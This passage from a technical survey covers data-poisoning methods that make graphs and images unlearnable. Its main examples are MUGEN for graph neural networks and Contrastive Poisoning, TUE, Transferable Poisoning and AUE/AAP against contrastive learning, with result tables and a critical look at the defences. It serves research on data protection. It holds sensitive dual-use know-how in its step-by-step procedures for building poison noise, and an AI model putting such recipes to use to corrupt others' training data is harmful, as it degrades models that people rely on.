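Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\mu_c$ is the centre of class $c$, and $s_c$ is the average distance of its members from that centre. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two classes each have a spread $s_c$ of 0.1 and their centres are 1 apart, the loss is $(0.1+0.1)/1 = 0.2$. It rises to 1 if the centres are 0.2 apart. Lowering the loss packs each class more tightly or moves the classes apart, and either change makes the planted pattern a clearer shortcut.

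The points in this calculation can be the feature changes or the vectors that the encoder computes from the altered data. Each point represents a whole graph in graph classification and a pair of nodes in link prediction, where the two classes are linked and unlinked pairs. MUGEN adds up the separability losses for the tasks the owner has chosen and can include the ordinary prediction losses.

The separability loss helps with some tasks more than others. On PROTEINS_full, a version of PROTEINS with numerical features, changes that lowered only the prediction loss didn't reduce a GCN's graph-classification accuracy. With the separability loss, accuracy fell by 16.1 points. But for node classification on the same dataset, the prediction loss alone lowered scores more for all four kinds of GNN. GraphSAGE's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.336 with the prediction loss alone and by 0.140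 with the separability loss. Liu, Zhao and Liu describe the separability loss as stronger overall, which is fair for graph classification but not for node classification on this dataset.

### Searching over categories

Atom types are harder to change than numerical features. GraphCloak's feature method temporarily represents a node's category as a list of adjustable numbers, one for each possible type. It updates these numbers by gradient steps, converts them to probabilities, and samples a category from them. It then enforces the budget on changes.

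The gradient step can lower the loss for the adjustable numbers while the category drawn from them raises it. Suppose an atom has probabilities of 0.6 for carbon, 0.3 for nitrogen and 0.1 for oxygen. One draw in ten would give oxygen, even if oxygen makes the molecule much harder to fit. Liu, Zhao and Liu found that 49.4% of these sampled updates on MUTAG raised the loss they were meant to lower. This may be one reason EMinF had no effect on the GCN in the 2023 MUTAG test.

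MUGEN searches over actual categories instead:

1. Freeze the surrogate and compute the gradient for every node.
2. Use the gradient to estimate the effect of each allowed category change, as in the word-substitution search for text.
3. Pick the most promising change in each graph. This may be a swap that undoes an earlier change and makes another, so a bad early choice needn't use up the budget.
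4. Compute the exact loss with all the chosen changes made together, and with a few of the best ones made separately.
5. Keep whichever option gives the lowest loss, but only if it improves on the current data.

Unlike the word search, MUGEN checks the best candidates before accepting any, so the loss can't rise while the surrogate is frozen. The loss can still rise once the surrogate trains again, and a lower training loss doesn't guarantee lower accuracy on clean graphs.

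In practice, the search lowered accuracy on MUTAG by 20 to 25 points, depending on the network, compared with 7 to 18 points for the older sampling method. These figures are averages over three runs, and the test set was tiny. Accuracies from single runs differ by multiples of 0.05, so each test molecule seems to count for about five points.

The new method also takes far less computation than the edge search. Preparing MUTAG took less than 40 seconds on an ordinary processor, and preparing ENZYMES took 8 to 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card. In the GraphCloak experiments, EMinS needed about 23 hours for MUTAG and 82 hours for ENZYMES, although the hardware may have differed.

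### Strong protection for some tasks and little for others

The table shows the scores on clean test data of models that Liu, Zhao and Liu trained on clean data, and how much those scores changed when the researchers trained on MUGEN's data instead. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed cases and false alarms. The surrogate was the same kind of network as the trainer's.

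| Task and dataset | GCN, clean | GCN, change | GraphSAGE, clean | GraphSAGE, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs, MUTAG | 0.883 | −0.223 | 0.859 | −0.307 |
| Graphs, ENZYMES | 0.512 | −0.287 | 0.705 | −0.507 |
| Graphs, PROTEINS_full | 0.675 | −0.165 | 0.642 | −0.279 |
| Nodes, ENZYMES | 0.723 | −0.018 | 0.956 | −0.015 |
| Nodes, PROTEINS_full | 0.657 | −0.028 | 0.860 | −0.203 |
| Nodes, Cora | 0.864 | −0.056 | 0.868 | −0.079 |
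| Nodes, PubMed | 0.901 | −0.240 | 0.900 | −0.195 |

On ENZYMES, GraphSAGE's score for classifying graphs fell to about 0.2, close to random guessing among six classes, but its score for classifying nodes was still 0.941. An owner who released this dataset would have protected the graph labels but left the node labels almost as easy to learn as before.

Link prediction was also hard to prevent. It is measured by AUC, the probability that the model scores a real link higher than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a GCN, AUC fell by 0.079 on Cora but by only 0.012 on PubMed. A likely reason is that the attack keeps the edges, and a model can often predict a missing link from the neighbours that two nodes share, regardless of the nodes' features.

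No dataset was used to test all three tasks. ENZYMES and PROTEINS_full were used for the graph and node tasks, Cora and PubMed for the node task and link prediction, and MUTAG for the graph task only. Liu, Zhao and Liu left out link prediction on the collections of small graphs because models trained on clean data already did poorly at it.

The changes often transferred to other networks, but not always, so an owner who doesn't know which network the trainer will use can't count on a large drop in score. On ENZYMES, changes computed on a GCN lowered GraphSAGE's graph score by 0.521, slightly more than those computed on GraphSAGE itself. On PROTEINS_full, changes computed on GraphSAGE lowered a GCN's graph score by only 0.035 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.104 between runs.

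A bigger budget didn't reliably help either. On PROTEINS_full, changes computed on a GCN lowered its graph-classification accuracy by 26.8 points when features could move by 0.1 standard deviations, 16.1 points at 0.2 and 14.3 points at 0.3. As with the meta-gradient attack, the method may be missing better combinations of changes, or the results may vary a lot.

### Whether to change edges or features

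Liu, Zhao and Liu compared their feature changes with GraphCloak's edge flips, pairing each of four surrogate networks with each of four networks the trainer might use. Averaged over the 16 combinations, feature changes lowered accuracy on ENZYMES by about 32 points, and edge flips lowered it by about 8. On MUTAG, feature changes lowered accuracy by about 21 points on average and edge flips by about 11, but edge flips were more effective in a few combinations. For example, flips computed on a GAT lowered a GCN's accuracy by 40 points, compared with 30 for feature changes.

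This is good evidence that MUGEN is the stronger method, but weaker evidence that changing features works better than changing edges. On ENZYMES, MUGEN could change every numerical feature of every node, while the edge method could flip only about a tenth as many edges as the graph had. MUGEN also had a newer loss and a better search. In the 2023 tests, which used the older methods for both features and edges, edge changes usually did better on molecules and proteins, and feature changes did better on social networks.

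Because the edges are unchanged, a trainer who suspects that the features are altered could discard the features and learn from the edges alone, just as the victim of an edge attack can discard the edges. The trainer would then lose only the accuracy that the features had added. The MUGEN experiments don't include this test, which would be particularly useful for molecules because their structure may reveal a lot about their class.

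The tests include three milder countermeasures, all on PROTEINS_full: randomly hiding features during training, randomly dropping edges, and adversarial training. None restored scores to the level of clean data, and models trained on MUGEN's data still did worse than models trained on data with random noise. Liu, Zhao and Liu also found that the changes lowered scores after self-supervised training, which doesn't use the labels at first. But as with early defences for GNNs, none of these tests used a countermeasure designed specifically for MUGEN. A purifier for node features, like those that restore altered images, would be a harder test.

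### Use by legitimate readers

Altering a graph makes sense only if some people can still use the altered version, because an owner who only wanted to stop others from using the graph could keep it private. The experiments give limited evidence that the altered version remains usable.

Liu, Fan and colleagues tested whether data altered for one task remained useful for another. They used Tox21, which records the results of several toxicity tests for each molecule, and a dataset of molecules labelled by smell. They chose pairs of barely related labels, altered the molecules to hide one label, and trained models to predict the other. They report that accuracy on the other label fell by less than 10 points, but the largest drop in their results is 11.98 points.

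Even a smaller drop can remove most of a dataset's value. On Tox21, SubInj lowered a GCN's accuracy from 76.0% to 37.0% on the hidden label and from 62.3% to 53.0% on the other label. The classes were roughly balanced, so guessing would score about 50%, and the second drop removed about three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

MUGEN worsens this conflict because it is designed to block training for every task the owner selects. It obstructs legitimate users who want to train a model for any of those tasks just as it does unauthorised ones. Liu, Zhao and Liu acknowledge this risk and advise owners to check the intended uses before releasing the data.

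People who use the data without training models on it may be less affected. MUGEN keeps every edge, so they can still study the true network of connections. Small shifts in numerical features may also be tolerable. Changed categories are more serious, since changing two atoms in a molecule makes it a different molecule, which may not be chemically possible. Chemistry software checks molecules before using them, and Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* that many graph edits made for backdoor attacks fail such checks.

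One solution is to let authorised users undo the changes before training. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues describes a method that does this for 3D point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. GraphCloak and MUGEN have no such feature, but an owner could keep a list of the changes and give it to authorised users.

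## Poisoning contrastive learning on images

Label hints, planted subgraphs and most noise on images work because they predict a label. Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels and uses them only later, to learn which vectors belong to which class. On CIFAR-10 it reaches about 92% accuracy, close to ordinary supervised training. Someone who had scraped protected photographs could therefore switch to contrastive learning and lose little accuracy. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, showed that this switch works against the standard attacks, and built the first availability attack aimed at contrastive learning.

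### The contrastive loss

For each training image, the trainer makes two random variants, called views, by cropping, flipping, shifting the colours and sometimes removing colour altogether. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. Views of different images are negatives, even if both images show dogs. The encoder turns each view into a vector, and the usual loss, InfoNCE, is low when positives are similar and negatives are not:

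$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s(z,z_k^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $z$ is the vector of one view, $z^+$ the vector of its positive, and $z_1^-,\dots,z_K^-$ the vectors of the negatives. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

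With a temperature of 0.5 and four negatives that each have a similarity of 0, each negative adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator. If the two views have a similarity of 0.5, the loss is $-\log\big(e/(e+4)\big) \approx 0.90$. If their similarity rises to 1, the loss falls to $-\log\big(e^2/(e^2+4)\big) \approx 0.43$.

On clean images, the encoder can lower the loss only by detecting what two different crops have in common, such as the texture of a dog's coat. If both views contain the same faint noise pattern, and the pattern survives the cropping and colour changes, the encoder can bring their similarity to 1 by responding to the pattern alone. The loss then falls just as far without the encoder learning anything about dogs.

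Researchers usually judge an encoder by a linear test. They freeze its weights, train a linear classifier on its output vectors using labelled images, and measure the classifier's accuracy on clean test images. A linear classifier is too simple to make up for a bad encoder, so a high score means the encoder has already separated the classes.

### How SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL differ

SimCLR is the simplest of the three methods that He and colleagues attacked. It passes both views through the same encoder and uses the other images in the batch as negatives.

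MoCo passes one of the two views through a second network, called a momentum encoder. Gradients don't train this network. After each training step, its weights $\xi$ move slightly towards the main encoder's weights $\theta$:

$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta$$

In these experiments $m$ was 0.99 for MoCo, so the momentum encoder's weights moved 1% of the way toward the query encoder's at each step. MoCo also keeps a queue of vectors from earlier batches to use as negatives.

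BYOL also has a momentum encoder, with $m = 0.999$, but uses no negatives. It trains the main branch to predict the momentum encoder's vector for the other view, with squared error as the loss. Researchers still group it with contrastive methods.

The momentum encoder in MoCo and BYOL is an extra obstacle for a poisoner. The noise has to make two networks with different weights give two views of an image the same vector, while against SimCLR it has to do this for only one network. Negatives also make poisoning harder because the loss for one image then depends on other images. The poisoner therefore can't split the work into 50,000 separate problems, which is possible with supervised noise.

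### Why noise made for supervised learning mostly fails

In tests by He and colleagues, error-minimising noise cut a supervised model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.9%, but SimCLR trained on the same images scored 91.3%, compared with 91.8% on clean data. Error-maximising noise cut the supervised model's accuracy to 8.7% and SimCLR's only to 81.5%. MoCo and BYOL did about as well as SimCLR.

One reason is that a pattern shared by a whole class is a poor way to match up views. In the example above, suppose one of the four negatives is another image of the same class, with the same pattern. An encoder that responds only to the pattern gives this negative a similarity of 1 as well, and the loss is about 0.88, only slightly below the initial 0.90. With ten equally common classes, only about one negative in ten shares the pattern, so the pattern still helps lower the loss, but a separate pattern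 for each image would lower it further.

The other reason is that contrastive training uses stronger augmentations. Supervised training usually flips images and shifts them slightly, while contrastive training also rescales crops and distorts the colours. Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's three colours with 0.299 of its red value, 0.587 of its green and 0.114 of its blue. If the noise adds 8 steps of red and removes 4 of green, the grey value changes by only $0.299 \times 8 - 0.587 \times 4 \approx 0.04$ steps, so the pattern disappears. Training on greyscale images had already undone most of the damage from error-minimising noise in supervised learning.

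Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) found mostly similar results in a larger retest. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, they ran 13 attacks designed for supervised learning against SimCLR. Ten left its accuracy between 86.1% and 90.6%, compared with 91.3% on clean data. The other three were all forms of error-maximising noise. The class-targeted version reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 48.4%, far below the 81.5% in the earlier paper.

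The difference probably arises because, for the linear test, He et al. trained the classifier on clean images, while Wang et al. trained it on the altered ones. When Wang et al. tried both, training on clean images recovered much of the accuracy lost to error-maximising noise, but little of the accuracy lost to noise built for contrastive learning.

This is consistent with Fowl and colleagues' finding that error-maximising noise carries real features of the wrong class. An encoder trained without labels can learn those features and still be useful. The harm comes later, when a linear classifier trained on altered images ties them to the wrong label. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, also trained the linear classifier on altered images and measured 75.33% accuracy for SimCLR under class-targeted noise.

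Which test is more realistic depends on the trainer. The clean test is closer to the situation of someone who scrapes a large collection and has a small labelled set of their own. Wang and colleagues argue that a careful owner would leave no unaltered images for anyone to use, but this is true only of that owner's images.

### How Contrastive Poisoning works

Contrastive Poisoning, the attack by He and colleagues, applies the idea behind error-minimising noise to the contrastive loss. The poisoner trains an encoder $f_\theta$ and the noise $\delta$ together, and both lower the same loss on batches of $B$ altered images:

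$$\min_{\theta,\;\|\delta(x)\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\,\{x_i+\delta(x_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)$$

The budget is again 8/255, and by default the poisoner alters every image. For sample-wise noise, the procedure is:

1. Choose a contrastive method, such as SimCLR, and train its encoder for 100 steps on images that carry the current noise.
2. Hold the encoder fixed. Take a batch of altered images, make two views of each, and compute the contrastive loss.
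3. Follow the gradient of the loss back through the network and through the augmentations to the noise. Move every value of the noise by 0.8/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip the total to the budget. Take five such steps on the batch, then go on to the next, for 100 batches.
4. Return to the first step, for 600 rounds in all.

The third step is possible because every augmentation in these methods is differentiable. A brightness change multiplies each pixel and its gradient by the same factor. A crop passes the gradient only to the pixels it kept. Because the augmentations are random, repeated updates reinforce noise that works under most crops and tints more than noise that works under only one.

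Attacking MoCo and BYOL requires a further change. These methods normally send gradients only through the main encoder, which is enough for training. But the noise also changes the momentum encoder's vector for the other view, so Contrastive Poisoning sends the noise gradient through both encoders. With sample-wise noise, adding the second path lowered MoCo's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.8% to 55.1% and BYOL's from 79.9% to 59.6%, so it accounts for much of the attack's strength against them.

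The class-wise version adds up the gradients of all images in a class before each step. It uses 200 rounds, each with 20 encoder steps and 20 noise steps. The rounds are short because each pattern gets updates from many images at once, so longer rounds would fit the noise too closely to the current encoder. This version requires labels, which the training it attacks does not need.

Making the noise takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, it took 8 to 12 hours on four graphics cards. On a single newer card, Liu and colleagues needed about 39 hours for the version based on BYOL, compared with 13 minutes for ordinary error-minimising noise.

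### Accuracy after poisoning

The table shows accuracy (%) in the linear test when the poisoner and the trainer used the same contrastive method. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and method | Clean | Random noise | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8 | 90.4 | 44.9 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 91.8 | 90.1 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
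| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2 | 90.7 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6 | 58.5 | 19.9 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 65.2 | 59.8 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 65.3 | 61.0 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 69.3 | 67.5 | 48.2 | 55.6 |

None of these scores is close to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets. But chance is a harsh standard for an attack on an encoder, because a linear classifier can beat it even on raw pixels. Yu and colleagues trained one on clean CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 49.9% accuracy on those same images. The comparison is rough because this is training accuracy, but it suggests that the worst SimCLR encoder in the table was little more useful than no encoder. On ImageNet-100, the encoder clearly still learned a lot.

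The poisoning also reduced accuracy on other datasets. An encoder trained with SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-10 images scored 16.7% in a linear test on clean CIFAR-100, down from 47.2%, and 43.1% on STL-10, another set of small photographs, down from 78.2%. When ImageNet-100 was the poisoned dataset, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell less, from 72.5% to 59.9%.

He et al. conclude that a momentum encoder makes contrastive learning more robust, because the noise has to work through two networks. Their results support this for sample-wise noise, but SimCLR, which has no momentum encoder, was the most robust to class-wise noise on CIFAR-10. When Liu et al. repeated the test, the most harmful version of the noise left SimCLR with 38.70% accuracy, MoCo with 38.41% and BYOL with 53.79%, so MoCo had no advantage over SimCLR there either.

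### A shortcut for matching views

The noise is still a shortcut, but it helps the encoder match views rather than predict labels. He et al. trained SimCLR on poisoned images, then measured the distance between the vectors of two views of the same image. The distance was always close to zero for poisoned images but could be as large as 1 for clean ones, which for cosine distance means that the two vectors had nothing in common. The encoder had learned to match the noise and could not match the pictures. Unlike most supervised noise, the noise computed against SimCLR was also not linearly separable by class.

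Wang and colleagues looked for the same sign in 16 attacks, 13 built for supervised learning and three for contrastive learning. For each attack, they measured how closely the encoder matched two views of the same image, and compared the results for poisoned and clean images. The larger the gap between the two, the lower SimCLR's accuracy tended to be, with a correlation of −0.82. Much of that correlation comes from the difference between the ten attacks that hardly worked and the six that did. Among the six, a larger gap didn't reliably mean more damage.

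### When the trainer uses a different method

An owner who publishes photographs can't know which contrastive method a trainer will use. The table below shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for each combination.

| Noise computed on | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, sample-wise | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| MoCo, sample-wise | 54.9 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| BYOL, sample-wise | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
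| SimCLR, class-wise | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| MoCo, class-wise | 60.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| BYOL, class-wise | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 |

Sample-wise noise computed on SimCLR does the most damage to SimCLR and very little to MoCo and BYOL. Both retests found this poor transfer, with MoCo at 69% to 79% accuracy and BYOL at 80% to 87%. Noise computed with a momentum encoder transfers better, probably because it has to work on two networks. Class-wise noise transfers best, and the patterns computed on the three methods have a similar chessboard texture.

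The choice of network mattered much less. Sample-wise noise computed with a ResNet-18 on SimCLR held SimCLR's accuracy to between 35.1% and 49.1% on four other kinds of network. The owner's main problem is therefore guessing the training method, and later attacks try to solve it by targeting both supervised and contrastive training.

### Supervised learners

A trainer might respond to contrastive poison by labelling the images and training a supervised classifier. He et al. report that this also fails, with the classifier reaching only about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whichever contrastive method produced the noise. They therefore call their attack the most generalisable of its kind.

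The result applies only to class-wise noise, which a model can easily use as a shortcut to predict the label. A trainer can also easily find the pattern shared by a class by averaging its images, and then subtract it.

Sample-wise noise, which does the most damage to SimCLR and MoCo, barely affects supervised learning. Liu and colleagues trained supervised models on three versions of it and measured accuracies of 93.46% to 93.80%, compared with 94.59% on clean data. Wang and colleagues found the same for noise computed on SimCLR and MoCo, but reported 11.0% for noise computed on BYOL, where Liu and colleagues measured 93.72%. That gap is too wide to be random variation. The 11.0% may come from class-wise noise, since it is close to the 10.1% in the original paper, although Wang and colleagues say they focus on sample-wise attacks. On CIFAR-100, they measured 74.7% with the BYOL noise and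 77.4% on clean data, which also suggests that sample-wise noise has little effect on supervised models.

The data owner has to choose between class-wise noise, which works against both supervised and contrastive training but is weaker against SimCLR and easier to remove, and sample-wise noise, which others can evade by labelling the data.

### Poisoning part of the data

In a dataset that mixes clean and poisoned images, sample-wise contrastive poison can make the model less accurate than training on the clean images alone, whereas images with supervised noise simply don't help. The table compares SimCLR's accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 when only some of the images carry noise with its accuracy when the trainer discards those images.

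| Share poisoned | Clean images only | With sample-wise poison | With class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70.6 | 59.1 | 76.5 |
| 80% | 78.6 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| 50% | 85.2 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 20% | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| 5% | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

When 90% of the images carry the sample-wise poison, an encoder trained on all the images scores 11.5 points lower than one trained on only the clean images. The difference falls to 1.5 points at 50% and disappears at 20%. The poisoned images may do harm because InfoNCE compares images with one another, so they also serve as negatives for clean images and give the encoder an easy way to tell the two apart. In these tests, keeping the images with the class-wise poison always gave better results than discarding them.

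He et al. describe their attack as much more resilient to partial poisoning than earlier ones. This description is fair for an owner who controls nearly the whole dataset, such as a hospital releasing its own X-rays. An outsider who controls 5% of a scraped collection would achieve almost nothing.

### Defences

The introduction to the same paper says that adversarial training, the best defence against supervised poison, cannot defend against Contrastive Poisoning. The paper's own results don't bear this out. They are accuracies (%) for SimCLR on CIFAR-10:

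| Defence | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 68.9 |
| Faint random noise (8/255) | 54.1 | 90.3 |
| Strong random noise (64/255) | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Light blur | 47.8 | 87.9 |
| Heavy blur | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| Cutting out a square (Cutout) | 47.7 | 75.0 |
| Adversarial training | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Matrix completion | 85.6 | 88.2 |

Adversarial training recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy that the sample-wise poison had removed. It stops the model from relying on the poison's faint patterns, as it does in supervised learning.

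The accuracy that adversarial training didn't recover was probably lost to the defence itself, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data. Liu and colleagues measured 81.22% accuracy for SimCLR on clean CIFAR-10 using a different adversarial method for contrastive learning. If the method used against Contrastive Poisoning lowers accuracy by about as much, the poison accounts for almost none of the remaining loss.

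Matrix completion, the defence that He and colleagues propose, did better than adversarial training, averaging 86.9% across the two poisons against 80.8%. It deletes a random quarter of the pixels, discards the weaker half of the patterns in the rest of the image, and fills in the missing pixels from the stronger half. This resembles the low-rank approximation in SVD-GCN and presumably works for a similar reason, that faint noise is mostly in the weak patterns. The paper gives no figure for matrix completion on clean images, so the defence itself may again account for part of the remaining gap to 91.8%.

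Nobody designed the noise to survive matrix completion, though. Contrastive Poisoning already passes gradients through cropping and colour changes, and a poisoner could try to pass them through the reconstruction step too, much as Mujkanovic and colleagues did with SVD-GCN's approximation.

The class-wise poison transfers best between contrastive methods, but a trainer can remove it with little effort. Random noise no stronger than the poison restored SimCLR's accuracy to 90.3%, and a light blur did nearly as well.

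Later tests have mostly used related poisons. Wang and colleagues tried several defences on transferable unlearnable examples, a contrastive poison with an added term to make it work on supervised learners. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.0% with random noise, 79.3% with a blur, 80.1% with adversarial training and 83.0% with AVATAR, which rebuilds images using a diffusion model. A light blur had done almost nothing against the original sample-wise noise, so a defence that works on one contrastive poison may not work on another.

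Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested Contrastive Poisoning against greyscale conversion, JPEG compression, strong augmentation and AVATAR in *APBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, using both SimCLR and MoCo. They concluded that existing attacks of every kind are badly inadequate for protecting privacy. Nobody seems to have published a test of newer defences against contrastive poison in 2025 or 2026.

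## Poisons for a training method the attacker does not know

Someone who scrapes a set of protected photographs can train on them in several ways. If a supervised classifier does badly, they can try SimCLR, then BYOL, or start from an encoder someone else trained on clean images, and keep whichever model works best. The owner has to choose the noise before any of this happens, so noise that ruins four training methods but not a fifth protects very little.

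### The trainer's best option

Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, turned this into a measure that they call worst-case unlearnability. Given a list of training methods $k = 1, \dots, K$, the owner looks for noise $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{k}\;\text{Acc}_k(\delta)$$

Here $\text{Acc}_k(\delta)$ is the clean test accuracy of a model trained with method $k$ on the altered data. The score is the accuracy of the trainer's best model, so the owner wants a low score. The five methods are ordinary supervised training, SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL with no momentum encoder.

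The CIFAR-10 results show that an average can be misleading. Contrastive Poisoning computed on SimCLR reduced accuracy to 38.7% for SimCLR and 29.2% for SimSiam, and the average over the five methods was about 62%, compared with 92% on clean data. But supervised training still reached 94.5%, one point less than on clean data. Class-targeted error-maximising noise, which was not designed for contrastive learning, scored 53.8%.

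The score depends on which methods are on the list, and adding methods can raise it but not lower it. The trainer also needs some clean test images to pick the best model, because a model that relies on the noise will usually do well on held-out images with the same kind of noise.

All of this assumes that the trainer wants to classify images, but they may want to use them for another task. In the preprint *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) train a noise generator on several vision tasks, holding some back in each round to check whether the noise carries over to a task it wasn't made for.

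### Class structure added to contrastive noise

*Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren et al., 2023) was an early attempt to make noise that works against both kinds of training. Its method, TUE, starts from Contrastive Poisoning, which makes two views of an image easy to match, and adds a class separability loss so that the noise also predicts the label. Liu, Zhao and Liu later used the same loss for graphs in MUGEN.

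TUE noise computed on SimCLR also works against ordinary supervised training. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it lowered supervised accuracy to 10.6% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, both close to chance. It transferred less reliably between contrastive methods. On CIFAR-10, the same noise held SimCLR to 48.1% but left BYOL at 79.5%. Computing the noise on MoCo instead lowered the trainer's best result to 60.1%. Computing it on SimSiam raised that result to 84.3%, and the noise had little effect even when the trainer also used SimSiam. The owner still has to guess which contrastive method the trainer will use, or at least pick a good one to compute the noise on.

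The protection against supervised training is also fragile. Liu and colleagues found that supervised contrastive learning, which uses the labels to treat all images of a class as positives, reached 84.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered by the SimCLR version of TUE. Wang and colleagues found that UEraser, a set of strong augmentations, raised the accuracy of ordinary supervised training to 93.2%. The part of the noise that encodes the class evidently doesn't survive heavy distortion.

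### Alternating between supervised and contrastive gradients

Transferable Poisoning, from a preprint by Liu and colleagues, doesn't use the loss of any particular contrastive method. It uses two general properties of a good contrastive encoder, called alignment and uniformity. For an encoder $f$ whose output vectors have length 1, the corresponding losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x^a)-f(x^b)\|^2 \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\,\mathbb{E}\; e^{-2\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2}$$

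Here $x^a$ and $x^b$ are two views of one image, while $x$ and $x'$ come from different images. The alignment loss is 0 when the two views get the same vector. The uniformity loss is 0 when every image gets the same vector, and $-4$ when the vectors of different images are all at right angles, so lowering it spreads the vectors out. Liu and colleagues report that noise computed on the sum of these losses transfers better between contrastive methods than noise computed on SimCLR, MoCo or BYOL.

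They combine this with error-minimising noise for supervised training. The surrogate has one encoder with two interchangeable output layers, and each of the 300 rounds goes through the whole dataset:

1. Train the encoder and the contrastive output layer on images that carry the current noise.
2. Hold them fixed, and take five gradient steps on each image's noise to lower the contrastive loss.
3. Train the same encoder and the classification layer to predict the labels.
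4. Hold these fixed, and take five steps on the noise to lower the classification loss.

Sharing the encoder matters a lot. The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for simpler ways to combine the two kinds of noise. The last column gives the trainer's best result across the five methods above and supervised contrastive learning.

| How the noise is made | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | Trainer's best |
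|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate noises at half strength, added together | 16.0 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Alternating between two separate surrogates | 17.7 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Error-maximising noise for the supervised part | 6.0 | 32.0 | 56.5 |
| Transferable Poisoning | 37.3 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

Liu and colleagues explain that when the two noises come from unrelated models, each acts much like random noise towards the other. Sharing the encoder weakens the poison against supervised training, where accuracy is about 20 points higher than with separate surrogates. Sharing is still better for the owner under the worst-case measure, because supervised training wasn't the trainer's best option anyway.

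### Strong augmentation in place of a contrastive loss

The two attacks by Wang and colleagues have no contrastive loss at all. Augmented unlearnable examples (AUE) repeat the error-minimising loop of Huang and colleagues, except that every image first goes through the cropping, colour shifts and greyscale conversion of contrastive training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\pi(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

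Here $\pi$ is a random augmentation, and the gradient passes back through it to the noise. Augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP) makes the same change to error-maximising noise. It trains a surrogate on strongly augmented clean images, then takes 250 gradient steps on each image's noise, with a new random augmentation at every step. The targeted version pushes each class towards the next class in the list, and the untargeted version raises the loss.

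A single setting between 0 and 1 controls the strength of the distortions. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.6 for AUE on CIFAR-10, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 52.4%.

Wang and colleagues argue that supervised training with strong augmentations partly imitates contrastive learning. If a classifier gives the right label to every distorted view of an image, any two views produce nearly the same output, and their feature vectors must also be close unless the final layer removes the difference. Noise that makes the labels easy to predict under heavy distortion should therefore make the views easy to match too. To check this, they trained a ResNet-18 with the strong augmentations and an ordinary classification loss. The InfoNCE loss fell along with the classification loss, although it was not used in training.

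They also prove a version of this for a simplified model with $n$ classes, $n$ features, a squared-error loss and a single negative. Let $E$ be the average loss, and suppose the final layer never shrinks the distance between two vectors to less than $\sigma$ times its size. With probability at least $1-2\sqrt{E}$, the outputs for two views $z$ and $z^+$ of an image then lie within $2\sqrt{n\sqrt{E}}$ of each other, and the argument gives a cosine similarity of

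$$s(z,z^+) > 1 - \frac{2n\sqrt{E}}{\sigma^2}$$

The bound is loose. With ten classes and $\sigma=1$, it guarantees a similarity of 0.9 only once the average loss falls to 0.000025. A real ResNet-18 also reduces 512 features to ten class scores, so two views can have very different features but similar scores, which cannot happen in the simplified model. The proof shows that the idea is coherent, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

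One of those experiments points to a plainer explanation for much of the effect. Wang and colleagues switched on one augmentation at a time while making the noise, then measured SimCLR's accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10:

| Augmentation used to make the noise | AUE | Targeted AAP |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 83.5 | 52.3 |
| Greyscale only | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| Colour shifts only | 79.4 | 52.9 |
| Rescaled crops only | 88.7 | 44.9 |
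| All three | 52.4 | 39.1 |

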